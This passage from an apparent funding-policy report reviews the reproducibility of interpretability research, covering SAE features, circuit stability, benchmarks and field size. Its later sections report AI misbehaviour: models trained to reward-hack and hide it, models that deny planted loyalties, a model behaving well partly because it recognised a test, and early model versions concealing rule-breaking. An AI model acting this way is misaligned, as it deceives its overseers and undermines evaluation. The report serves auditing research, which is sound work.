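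The design of the SAE also affects the result. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, an older open model, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises the total activity of the features. The newer "top-k" design, which keeps only the k strongest features on each input, is easier to tune, but its features are less reproducible across seeds.

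A larger experiment had more encouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The team used smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose and matched features using only the decoder, the part of the SAE that converts features back into model activations, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

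Gerasimov and colleagues then disabled features to see which ones mattered. They disabled four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Disabling the stable features still did much more damage, both to the SAE's reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to surface details such as punctuation or pieces of words.

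Gerasimov and colleagues found that the SAEs' unstable features were not pure noise either. The features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activations. Similarly, two surveyors can map a flat field using different axes, one north and east and the other northeast and northwest, and both can give the position of every tree. A claim about the region as a whole may therefore hold up even when a claim about one feature in it doesn't. Unfortunately, claims about single features are the easiest for people outside the field to understand and use.

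### Circuits and the sample of sentences

Researchers usually look for a circuit using a sample of sentences. They estimate how much each connection in the model matters for each sentence, average the estimates, and keep the connections with the highest averages. A different sample gives slightly different averages, so some connections near the cut-off enter or leave the circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much this changes the result. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification (the sentence about Mary and John), subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. To find the circuits, they used edge attribution patching and its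 variants, which use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. This takes far less computing than patching every connection directly on every sentence.

Their main test was the bootstrap, a standard technique in statistics. From a dataset of, say, 1,000 sentences, the researcher draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some sentences appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times, found a circuit each time and compared the circuits in pairs. They used the same kind of ratio that network dissection uses for lamps:

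overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

Suppose one run finds a circuit of 40 connections, another finds one of 50, and they share 30. Together they contain 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different connections, so the overlap is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5.

A reviewer could fairly conclude that the agreement is not a coincidence. If the model has 10,000 connections, two random circuits of these sizes would share 0.2 connections on average (40 × 50 ÷ 10,000), and these two share 30. She couldn't conclude that the other 30 connections, each of which appears in only one circuit, belong to the mechanism. A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean "half right", because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would be only 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8.

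She would probably ask for a test of the 30 shared connections on their own, and for many more runs, since two runs give only one comparison. If the shared connections reproduce the behaviour on new sentences, the team has a smaller and better-supported circuit than either original. If they don't, the behaviour probably depends on connections that the method finds only some of the time.

The real overlaps were close to this example when the researchers redrew the sentences, and higher when they changed the data in other ways.

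| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences redrawn from one dataset (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The paraphrase row isn't directly comparable with the others because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, whose sentences were too simple to paraphrase. Still, it is surprising that rewording the sentences changed the circuits less than resampling them did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original sentences, with repeats making up the rest, and so behaves like a smaller dataset. If so, some of the instability comes from using too few sentences, which is easy to fix.

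Using more sentences won't remove all of the variation. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without the gradient shortcut, a connection's effect typically varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average. With the shortcut, the variation was often larger than the average. The model may process different sentences in somewhat different ways, so a single circuit for "the task" is a summary across many sentences.

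The settings made an even bigger difference. On the year task, two reasonable configurations found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-following Llama model, with only three connections in common. On indirect object identification, circuits of six and nine connections had one in common. The year task is the stronger evidence, because its two circuits worked about equally well, each disagreeing with the model on only about 20% of the inputs, yet they overlapped very little. On indirect object identification, every configuration produced a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the inputs, and there is little reason to expect similar circuits from a method that fails to find the mechanism.

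The choice of intervention also changed the circuits. When the researchers corrupted the input by adding random noise to the model's encoding of the words, different amounts of noise produced circuits with different connections. This is partly reasonable, since small and large disturbances may travel through different connections. A team can report both results without contradiction if it states how much noise it used, but presenting either one as the single circuit for the behaviour is misleading.

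The analysis covers one family of methods and three simple tasks, and other methods may do better. Results also varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, so a program to find circuits in large models can't rely on results from small ones carrying over.

### Several circuits, one behaviour

Better sampling would not help if several different circuits explained the behaviour equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit.

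The network computed XOR, a logical function whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps are different.

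The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 ways per circuit to label the neurons with logical operations that fitted their activations, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. Every match passed a causal test in which changing the neurons had exactly the effect that the procedure predicted.

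These totals slightly overstate the disagreement, because they count the same procedure in two sets of neurons as two explanations. But the network passed the test for two different procedures, so the test could not determine which one the network used. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either.

Nobody knows how far this applies to language models. In the experiments, the typical number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, which suggests that the problem is worse in large models. But training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, so the many things a language model learns might reduce it too. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over from toy networks, though they reasonably ask anyone who believes it doesn't to show why.

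How much it matters if the methods give different answers depends on how the answers will be used. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, an auditor who only wants to predict when a model will fail could accept either of two circuits that predict equally well. But if an engineer disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour, the model may still be able to produce it through the other. A grant reviewer should therefore ask for a unique explanation only if the proposal needs one.

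### How published studies hold up

One dispute shows how long such a question can take to settle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that learn to work out the single reordering that results from doing two reorderings in a row, such as two shuffles of five cards. They explained the networks' method in terms of matrices that represent the reorderings. That December, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up exactly for shuffles of five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks sort the reorderings into families called cosets.

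Both papers passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third paper, from 2025, found that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. This should partly reassure a funder, because other researchers repeated the work, noticed the conflict and resolved it. But that took about two years, even though the networks were far smaller than any commercial model, and the original reviewers had no shared standard that would have exposed the problem.

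Reviewers also rarely have time to run a paper's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system of AI agents to run it. The system checks whether the code supports the written claims, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or another model. The team applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research and had human experts assess the same work with the same checklists. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and reported 51 more that they missed.

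More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many were mundane, such as missing software packages or code that no longer matched the model's internal layout. Others affected the conclusions. In one project, the reported correlation used to measure a circuit's quality was 0.66, but the replication got 0.72. The original value came from only a subset of the examples.

The 90% failure rate cannot be applied to the published literature, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and people wrote only ten. The experts were three members of the research team, and only one reviewed each project, so "missed by human reviewers" means missed by one person in about two hours. The system also ran each check three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which makes long lists of problems more likely. For a funder, the best evidence in the study is probably the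 comparison with a version of the system that could not run code. That version agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, against more than 80% for the full system, which suggests that paying someone to run the code is worthwhile.

In a broader assessment, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate four families of methods on three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes. It is predictive if it lets researchers anticipate behaviour they haven't yet observed.

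| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to base its output on concepts that experts named before training, so it is an alternative to explaining an existing model. "Attention" means treating the words a model attends to as its reasons. The table does not include circuits or activation patching, although mechanistic researchers rely heavily on both.

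The grades are informed opinion from a position paper. The "No" for the reproducibility of SAEs is based partly on Paulo and Belrose's experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm that experiment's result. Fazl Barez co-wrote this paper, Lan and colleagues' call for guidelines, and the large survey of the field, so the three papers' agreement that standards are too low should count for less than agreement among three separate groups.

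### What does repeat

With the model, the two prompts and the component fixed, activation patching should give the same result for any group using the same software. Groups can get different results when they make different choices about the setup. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of corrupted prompt can change the outcome, and that the ranking of components can depend on whether the researcher scores the model's raw outputs or its probabilities. A funding program can reduce this disagreement by specifying these choices in advance.

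Probing is the only family of methods with a clear "Yes" for reproducibility in Lee and colleagues' table. This is expected mathematically, because training the usual linear probe can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one, so different random seeds lead to essentially the same probe. That probe can still fail on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on.

Some findings have also held up in later work. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in a text, the head helps the model predict "Smith" after the next "Mary". Researchers described these heads in the early 2020s and have since found them in many transformer models. They can be found by giving a model a random sequence repeated twice in one input and checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the item that followed the current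 one the first time. Few proposed circuits have such a quick and unambiguous test.

Researchers also share more tools than they used to. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and the similar Llama Scope provide SAEs for open models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people browse the features. Two groups that use the same published SAE can discuss the same feature, which removes much of the everyday inconvenience of seed instability.

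Training every SAE from the same seed doesn't remove the instability, and can hide it. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope began from one seed. Another group had used those SAEs to match features across the model's layers, and its encouraging results probably depended in part on the shared seed. A publicly funded library of features should therefore include SAEs trained from several seeds for at least some layers, even though this would multiply the cost of training them.

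### Standards for reporting

The simplest remedy is to report how much a result varies. In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap draws, and call a circuit stable only if that average exceeds a tentative threshold of 0.8. As the example of the circuits with 40 and 50 connections shows, a method that returns circuits of varying sizes can fail this test even if the core connections never change. Reporting the size of each circuit and the connections common to nearly all of them would help.

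The calculation need not take much computing. A researcher who stores each connection's score on each sentence can resample the sentences and average the stored scores again, rerunning the model only to check how well each circuit works. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to justify their settings and to repeat the analysis with different strengths of intervention.

Each extra seed requires another full SAE training run, but Barez and colleagues still recommend reporting how stable features are across seeds, along with reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to reduce the instability. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. If this works on larger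 models, a shared facility could train the set of SAEs once and publish the combined one.

Researchers also need to check that their methods don't find patterns where none exist. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produced features with plausible automatic explanations. Those transformers had learned nothing, so a plausible explanation alone is not evidence that a feature is real. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that include this kind of control, testing on randomly chosen data, and reporting negative cases.

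Their larger proposal is a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and gradually turn what they learn into common guidelines. They point to biology, where researchers agreed in 2001 on the minimum information that a report of a gene-expression experiment must include. Lan and colleagues don't want their guidelines to become a rigid test of quality, and say that nobody should rely on them until they have been shown to work in practice.

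Funders are well placed to speed this up because they can require a bootstrap analysis in the grant and pay for the time it takes. A journal reviewer can ask for one only after the work is finished, when the researchers have good reason to resist. Agencies could start now by requiring and funding variance reporting and working code, since both are useful whichever method the field eventually adopts.

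### How fast the methods change

The standard SAE for language models dates from 2023. By the end of 2024, researchers had introduced at least four redesigns: gated, JumpReLU, top-k and batch top-k. That year they also introduced transcoders, which imitate what one block of the model does to its input, and crosscoders, which are used to look for features across several layers. Cross-layer transcoders followed in 2025, for building circuits out of features. Barez and colleagues report that people now use the original design mainly as a baseline.

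A three-year grant that began in late 2023 would end in late 2026, and a five-year grant in 2028. If an applicant had promised to spend either one refining the original SAE, other researchers would have been using it as the baseline for newer methods to improve on well before her grant ended.

Fast turnover can be healthy, and some of these designs fixed real defects. But Barez and colleagues observe that new designs appear faster than anyone can study and replicate the existing ones. They also observe that few comparisons check whether the difference between two designs is larger than the difference between two seeds of the same design. Without that check, some of the apparent progress may be luck.

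The dictionaries also go out of date when new models replace old ones. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and had to produce a new collection for Gemma 3 in 2025. The problems and the tests last longer. Researchers were already using patching in 2020. The sentence about Mary and John was still a standard test case in 2026, four years after researchers first described a circuit for it. An applicant can therefore commit to a behaviour, an open model and a test of success, and stay free to replace the method.

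## Can a funder measure whether the research is making progress?

A grant that specifies a test but lets researchers choose the method is useful only if the test is good. Interpretability researchers have proposed many tests, from checks on a single circuit to exercises in finding hidden faults. There are many results for the narrow tests but few for those that resemble practical use.

### Scoring a circuit

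Circuit researchers most often report faithfulness. For the sentence about Mary and John, the researcher again takes the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over many similar sentences. She measures this for the full model. Then she ablates every component, which means replacing its activation with one that carries no information about the right answer, and measures it again. Finally she ablates everything except the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combine the three numbers like this:

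faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) ÷ (full model score − ablated score)

If the circuit scores 3.3, the ablated model 0.5 and the full model 4.0, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 ÷ 3.5 = 0.8. Subtracting the ablated score gives an empty circuit a faithfulness of 0, even if the ablated model is still slightly more likely to output the right name.

Faithfulness compares average scores, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that the circuit gives the model's answer 80% of the time. Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two sentences, and the circuit scores 7.5 on one and 0.5 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 1, even though its scores are far from the model's on both sentences. Values can exceed 1 when the circuit gives the right answer a higher average score than the model does.

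The result depends on how the researcher ablates. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over many sentences, and 0.644 when they used activations from a sentence with different names. If a contract required 0.9, the same circuit would pass with the first method and fail with the second.

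Their main finding is that the circuit reproduces few of the model's mistakes. With average activations, it chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit chooses between two names, so tossing a coin would have reproduced about half of the errors. Errors are too rare to affect faithfulness much. In one of the test sets, GPT-2 small got only 225 of 26,000 sentences wrong.

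The circuit missed those errors because it left out parts of the model that caused them. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 attention heads at particular word positions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in that test set, up from 14.2%, and lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on the sentences the model got right. Restoring random heads or simply shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name worked less well. But the shift still recovered some errors, so a funder who uses error agreement as a measure should require a similar control.

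Not all circuits fail to reproduce a model's errors. In a small model that completes descriptions of computer code, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Some errors are also near-ties between a wrong answer and the right one, so any slight change to the model can flip them. But auditors usually examine a model because it did something wrong, and a circuit that explains only its correct answers is of little use to them.

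Faithfulness also can't show whether the model needs the circuit. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the right name if the main name-copying heads stop working. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that disabling the main heads lowered the model's score by only 0.14, while disabling the backups lowered it by 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When the researchers also held later components at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

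They therefore measure how much performance a task loses when they disable its circuit, then subtract the average loss on other tasks. Before the subtraction, one widely used method did well on four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. After it, the method's score was negative on three of the tasks, because disabling the supposed circuit hurt the other tasks more than the intended one. An agency that hopes to remove a dangerous ability from a model without ruining the rest should ask for the score after subtraction.

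### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every method on five dimensions and report all of them, including the unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | Question | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which changing those parts has a meaningful effect |
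| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Agreement between runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them, and performance left with only them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

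The circuit score of 0.8 falls under causal validity, where Barez and colleagues include a similar measure called sufficiency. Their formula leaves out the ablated score, so the same circuit gets 3.3 ÷ 4.0 = 0.825, and an empty circuit gets 0.125 instead of 0. The difference is small here, but it would be large for a task on which the ablated model still scores about half as well as the full model.

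Barez and colleagues calculate a component's specificity by dividing its effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If disabling the component lowers performance by 3 points on the target and 0.5 points on each of two controls, its specificity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. With ten such controls, the same component scores 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38. A contract therefore has to list the controls, or a team can improve its score by testing fewer of them.

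The list is a good reporting requirement for a grant. It's less suitable as a pass-or-fail test, because Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and that evaluating all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies. Evaluating the last dimension requires experiments with people, which were already expensive in DARPA's XAI program.

### Shared benchmarks

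The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, comes closest to a common test. It covers four tasks (the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and uses four open language models, the largest with eight billion parameters. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores them on private data. For the Mary and John task, the private data includes names that are not in the public test set.

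In the circuit half of the benchmark, a method has to produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and the benchmark uses two measures based on it. The first is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second, called CMD, is the area between the curve and the line at a faithfulness of 1, where a circuit matches the full model, so 0 is best. A circuit that overshoots the model, with faithfulness above 1, improves the first measure but worsens the second.

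Seven months after the benchmark appeared, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of an open competition on it. The table gives CMD for some task-model pairs.

| Task and model | Random circuits | Best method in the original paper | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
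| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

These methods do far better than random circuits, so they are finding something real. But the familiar task leaves almost no room for improvement, and no team entered the hardest one, possibly for lack of computing power. Only three teams submitted circuits, and Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the measure.

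A newer comparison shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, trained a method to find circuits for all twelve pairings of task and model in MIB. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with their own method, JuntaLearner, on the public test data. When each pairing is scored as 1 − CMD, for a perfect total of 12, JuntaLearner got 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution got 1.0. Matryoshka attribution was ahead on the area under the curve, mostly because its circuits outperformed the model. Each group could truthfully claim to have won, so an agency has to choose the measure before it sees any results. If the aim is to explain what the model does, CMD is the better choice because it gives no credit for a circuit that outperforms the model.

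The other half of MIB tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, a person carries a one when adding 17 + 25 but not when adding 30 + 47. If a team has found where a model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

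SAEs did poorly when Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up Gemma-2's activations to find where the model stores the position of the right answer to a science question. A method that learned directions from labelled examples averaged 76%, while selecting among the model's neurons gave 63% and selecting among SAE features gave 54%. The task favours methods that learn from labelled examples, but the neurons had no such advantage over the SAE features.

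For the carried digit, every method scored at chance on Gemma-2, and the best average on Llama-3.1 was 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carried digit at all. A program manager would find these results hard to interpret, since a low score can mean that the method is bad or that the hypothesis about the model is wrong.

High scores can mislead too. In the competition, one team used more flexible, non-linear methods to raise the average score for finding the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have.

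SAEBench, released in 2025, evaluates only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It scores more than 200 of them on eight measures, from how well an SAE reconstructs activations to whether researchers can use it to remove a gender bias. SAEs that did better on the standard technical measures did not reliably do better on the practical ones. This matters for grants because reconstruction error is easy to compute, but a team can reduce it every quarter without producing anything more useful.

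AxBench, also from 2025, compares SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a model's activations and steering the model towards it. A second language model scores each steered answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. An answer that fails completely on any of the three, such as one that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question, gets an overall score of zero. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's internals. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

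Other researchers later found that the choice of features was part of the problem. Steering with SAEs improved two- to threefold when they picked features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them. AxBench is valuable to a funder mainly because it includes prompting as a simple baseline, without which the same SAE results could easily have looked like success.

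### Tests with a known answer

Most of these scores measure only whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour. To check whether the explanation is correct, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know.

MIB includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified, so they can check whether a method ranks the connections correctly. The score is the chance that a connection from the real circuit ranks above one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Exact activation patching scored only 0.28, although it had one of the best CMD results on GPT-2 small. The researchers had to run it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, a method can do very well on faithfulness in one model and rank connections worse than chance in another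 where the circuit is known.

Planting a hidden behaviour in a model makes a more realistic test for safety. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know what the behaviour was then had three days to investigate. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

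This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of interpretability. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and searching the data helped them a lot. One team used an SAE to search it. To measure what the internals add, Anthropic would have had to give the fourth team the data but not the internals.

AuditBench (2026) allows larger comparisons, with 56 models that have 14 planted behaviours between them, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which the models deny when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only generate varied prompts and analyse the answers. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. A developer could therefore make a detection tool look better by testing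 it on behaviours planted in the way that is easiest to detect.

Some newer tools are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain words. Barez and colleagues point out that such a tool may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and guess the rest, as anyone who read the prompt could. Recent studies found this shortcut to be common. A planted-behaviour test can expose it if the prompts give no hint of the behaviour.

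### Does looking inside help anyone?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations worked almost perfectly, including on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes that used SAE features did clearly worse on those new kinds. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

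That December it described a wider change of direction, which it called pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers would no longer make reverse-engineering a whole model their main goal. They would start from a safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if that means prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. This is close to how a mission program works. A funder should take the change seriously because it came from one of the largest groups in the field, which had good reason to hope that SAEs would succeed.

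The negative result applies to SAEs more than to internal methods in general. The probe that outperformed them is also an internal method, and Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it was using probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. These probes are useful and take little compute, but they don't explain how the model works, so a program that funds explanations can't count them as a success without changing its goal.

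The stronger cases for SAEs involve faults that nobody had specified in advance. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI studied models that behaved badly in many subjects after being trained on wrong answers in just one. They used an SAE to find a feature linked to morally dubious characters. Amplifying this feature made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the behaviour of a misbehaving model. In some models, the feature became active before the team's behavioural tests detected a problem. A probe could probably have found the same direction, but only if someone had known to look for it.

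Lee and colleagues cite an earlier practical success called Sieve, in which researchers used SAE features to control how a model handles regular expressions, a notation for searching text. They say this success is hard to repeat because steering along one feature can work on some inputs and fail on others. In one study, researchers found a feature for refusing harmful requests when they used chat data, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

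Developers have begun to use interpretability methods in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, which the original test scores could not have shown. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic examined episodes in which early versions had broken rules and hidden the evidence. Features associated with concealment were active during these episodes, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

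These are probably the best examples so far of internal methods contributing to a real decision about a model, but they are still weak evidence for a public funder. Suppressing a representation can disturb a model in other ways, and the second case relies on labels that researchers gave to the features. Nobody outside the company can repeat either analysis, because the models are closed. No behavioural team was given the same time and budget to find the same problems.

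### A milestone for a contract

An agency that wants to know whether interpretability helps auditors could write the following into a contract:

> In month 24, an independent evaluator gives the interpretability team 60 open language models. Forty contain one planted harmful behaviour each, and twenty contain none. Developers released at least half of the underlying models after the agency signed the contract. The team has one working day per model to report any planted behaviour and what triggers it. A baseline team with the same staff, time and computing budget studies the same models using only their outputs. The interpretability team passes if it correctly identifies at least eight more behaviours than the baseline team and raises a false alarm on at most two of the twenty clean models.

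Requiring a lead of eight limits the role of luck. If both teams have a true success rate of 50% at finding the behaviours, the interpretability team will lead by eight or more only about 5% of the time. If its true rate is 80% and the baseline team's is 50%, it will do so about 87% of the time. With ten planted models instead of forty, chance would affect the result much more.

Parts of this already exist. AuditBench shows how to plant behaviours in models and compare tools for finding them, and AxBench shows why the baseline has to be strong. MIB has a private test set, but its models are public, so a team can study them for years before being tested.

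No current benchmark supplies forty independent cases on unfamiliar models. The calculation about luck assumes that success on one model is unrelated to success on the next. That assumption fails if several models share a behaviour, as the 56 models in AuditBench do. The evaluator would have to build a new set of cases and keep it secret. AI Forge, the program that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, asks for benchmarks, so public money could conceivably fund such a set.

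The pass mark is also only statistical. Eight extra detections are unlikely to be luck, but whether they justify the cost of examining a model's internals depends on how much harm those behaviours would do if missed. The agency should ask the people who will use the tool to make that judgement before it signs.

The biggest remaining problem is the difference between planted behaviours and faults that arise by accident. Developers could help by keeping old versions of their models and a confidential record of the faults they later found in them. An evaluator could mix a few of these models in with the ones that have planted behaviours. There would be too few to set a pass mark, but the results would give the agency some idea of whether success on planted behaviours carries over to accidental faults.

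## Are there enough academic researchers to do and review the work?

The contract above needs one group to plant faults in models, another to look for them, and a third to design and mark the test. If the people in these groups have all written papers together, the result won't convince many people outside the field. A funder therefore has to know how many interpretability researchers work at universities and how closely connected they are.

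### Counting the field

The number of papers counted each year depends mostly on the search term. Searching for "interpretability" also returns papers on topics such as heat maps for medical images and user studies, while searching for "mechanistic interpretability" misses researchers who do the work under another name. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". Submissions to specialist meetings are a better guide, because the authors decided that their work belonged there.

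The field's own workshop has met three times at two of the largest machine learning conferences. It received 143 submissions at ICML in 2024, 320 at NeurIPS in 2025 and 801 at ICML in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report more than 600 attendees at the 2025 meeting. The 2026 workshop was one of only 44 that ICML (2026) accepted from 247 proposals.

The workshop's total grew 5.6-fold in two years, partly because its rules changed. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The call for the 2026 edition, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), welcomed papers from that year's main ICML conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. Adding the workshop's total to a conference's total will therefore count some papers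 twice.

Another part of the growth comes from people working alone, often with a lot of help from AI. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six papers. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the paper cited work that doesn't exist. But most of the growth comes from papers with two or more authors, which rose from about 130 to about 610.

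The older meeting, BlackboxNLP, is a yearly workshop on analysing neural networks that process language. BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. Mechanistic interpretability is first in its list of fifteen topics, but at least one accepted paper, on bias in language models that grade other models' answers, has little to do with circuits.

One of the main general conferences on language processing made explainability its special theme for 2026. ACL (2026) received 124 submissions to the theme, out of 12,148 overall. It accepted 56 of them (45%), against about 37% for the whole conference, so its reviewers don't seem to regard the subject as weak. The conference has also had a regular interpretability track since 2020, but the program chairs' message gives no figure for it.

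| Meeting | Submissions | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2024 | 143 | Work on model internals, without papers already accepted elsewhere |
| Same workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | Work that uses a network's internal states to understand it |
| Same workshop, ICML 2026 | 801 | All aspects of the field, with papers from the main conference allowed |
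| BlackboxNLP, November 2025 | 99 | Any analysis of language networks |
| Explainability theme, ACL, July 2026 | 124 | Explanation of language models in general, including work on bias and training data |

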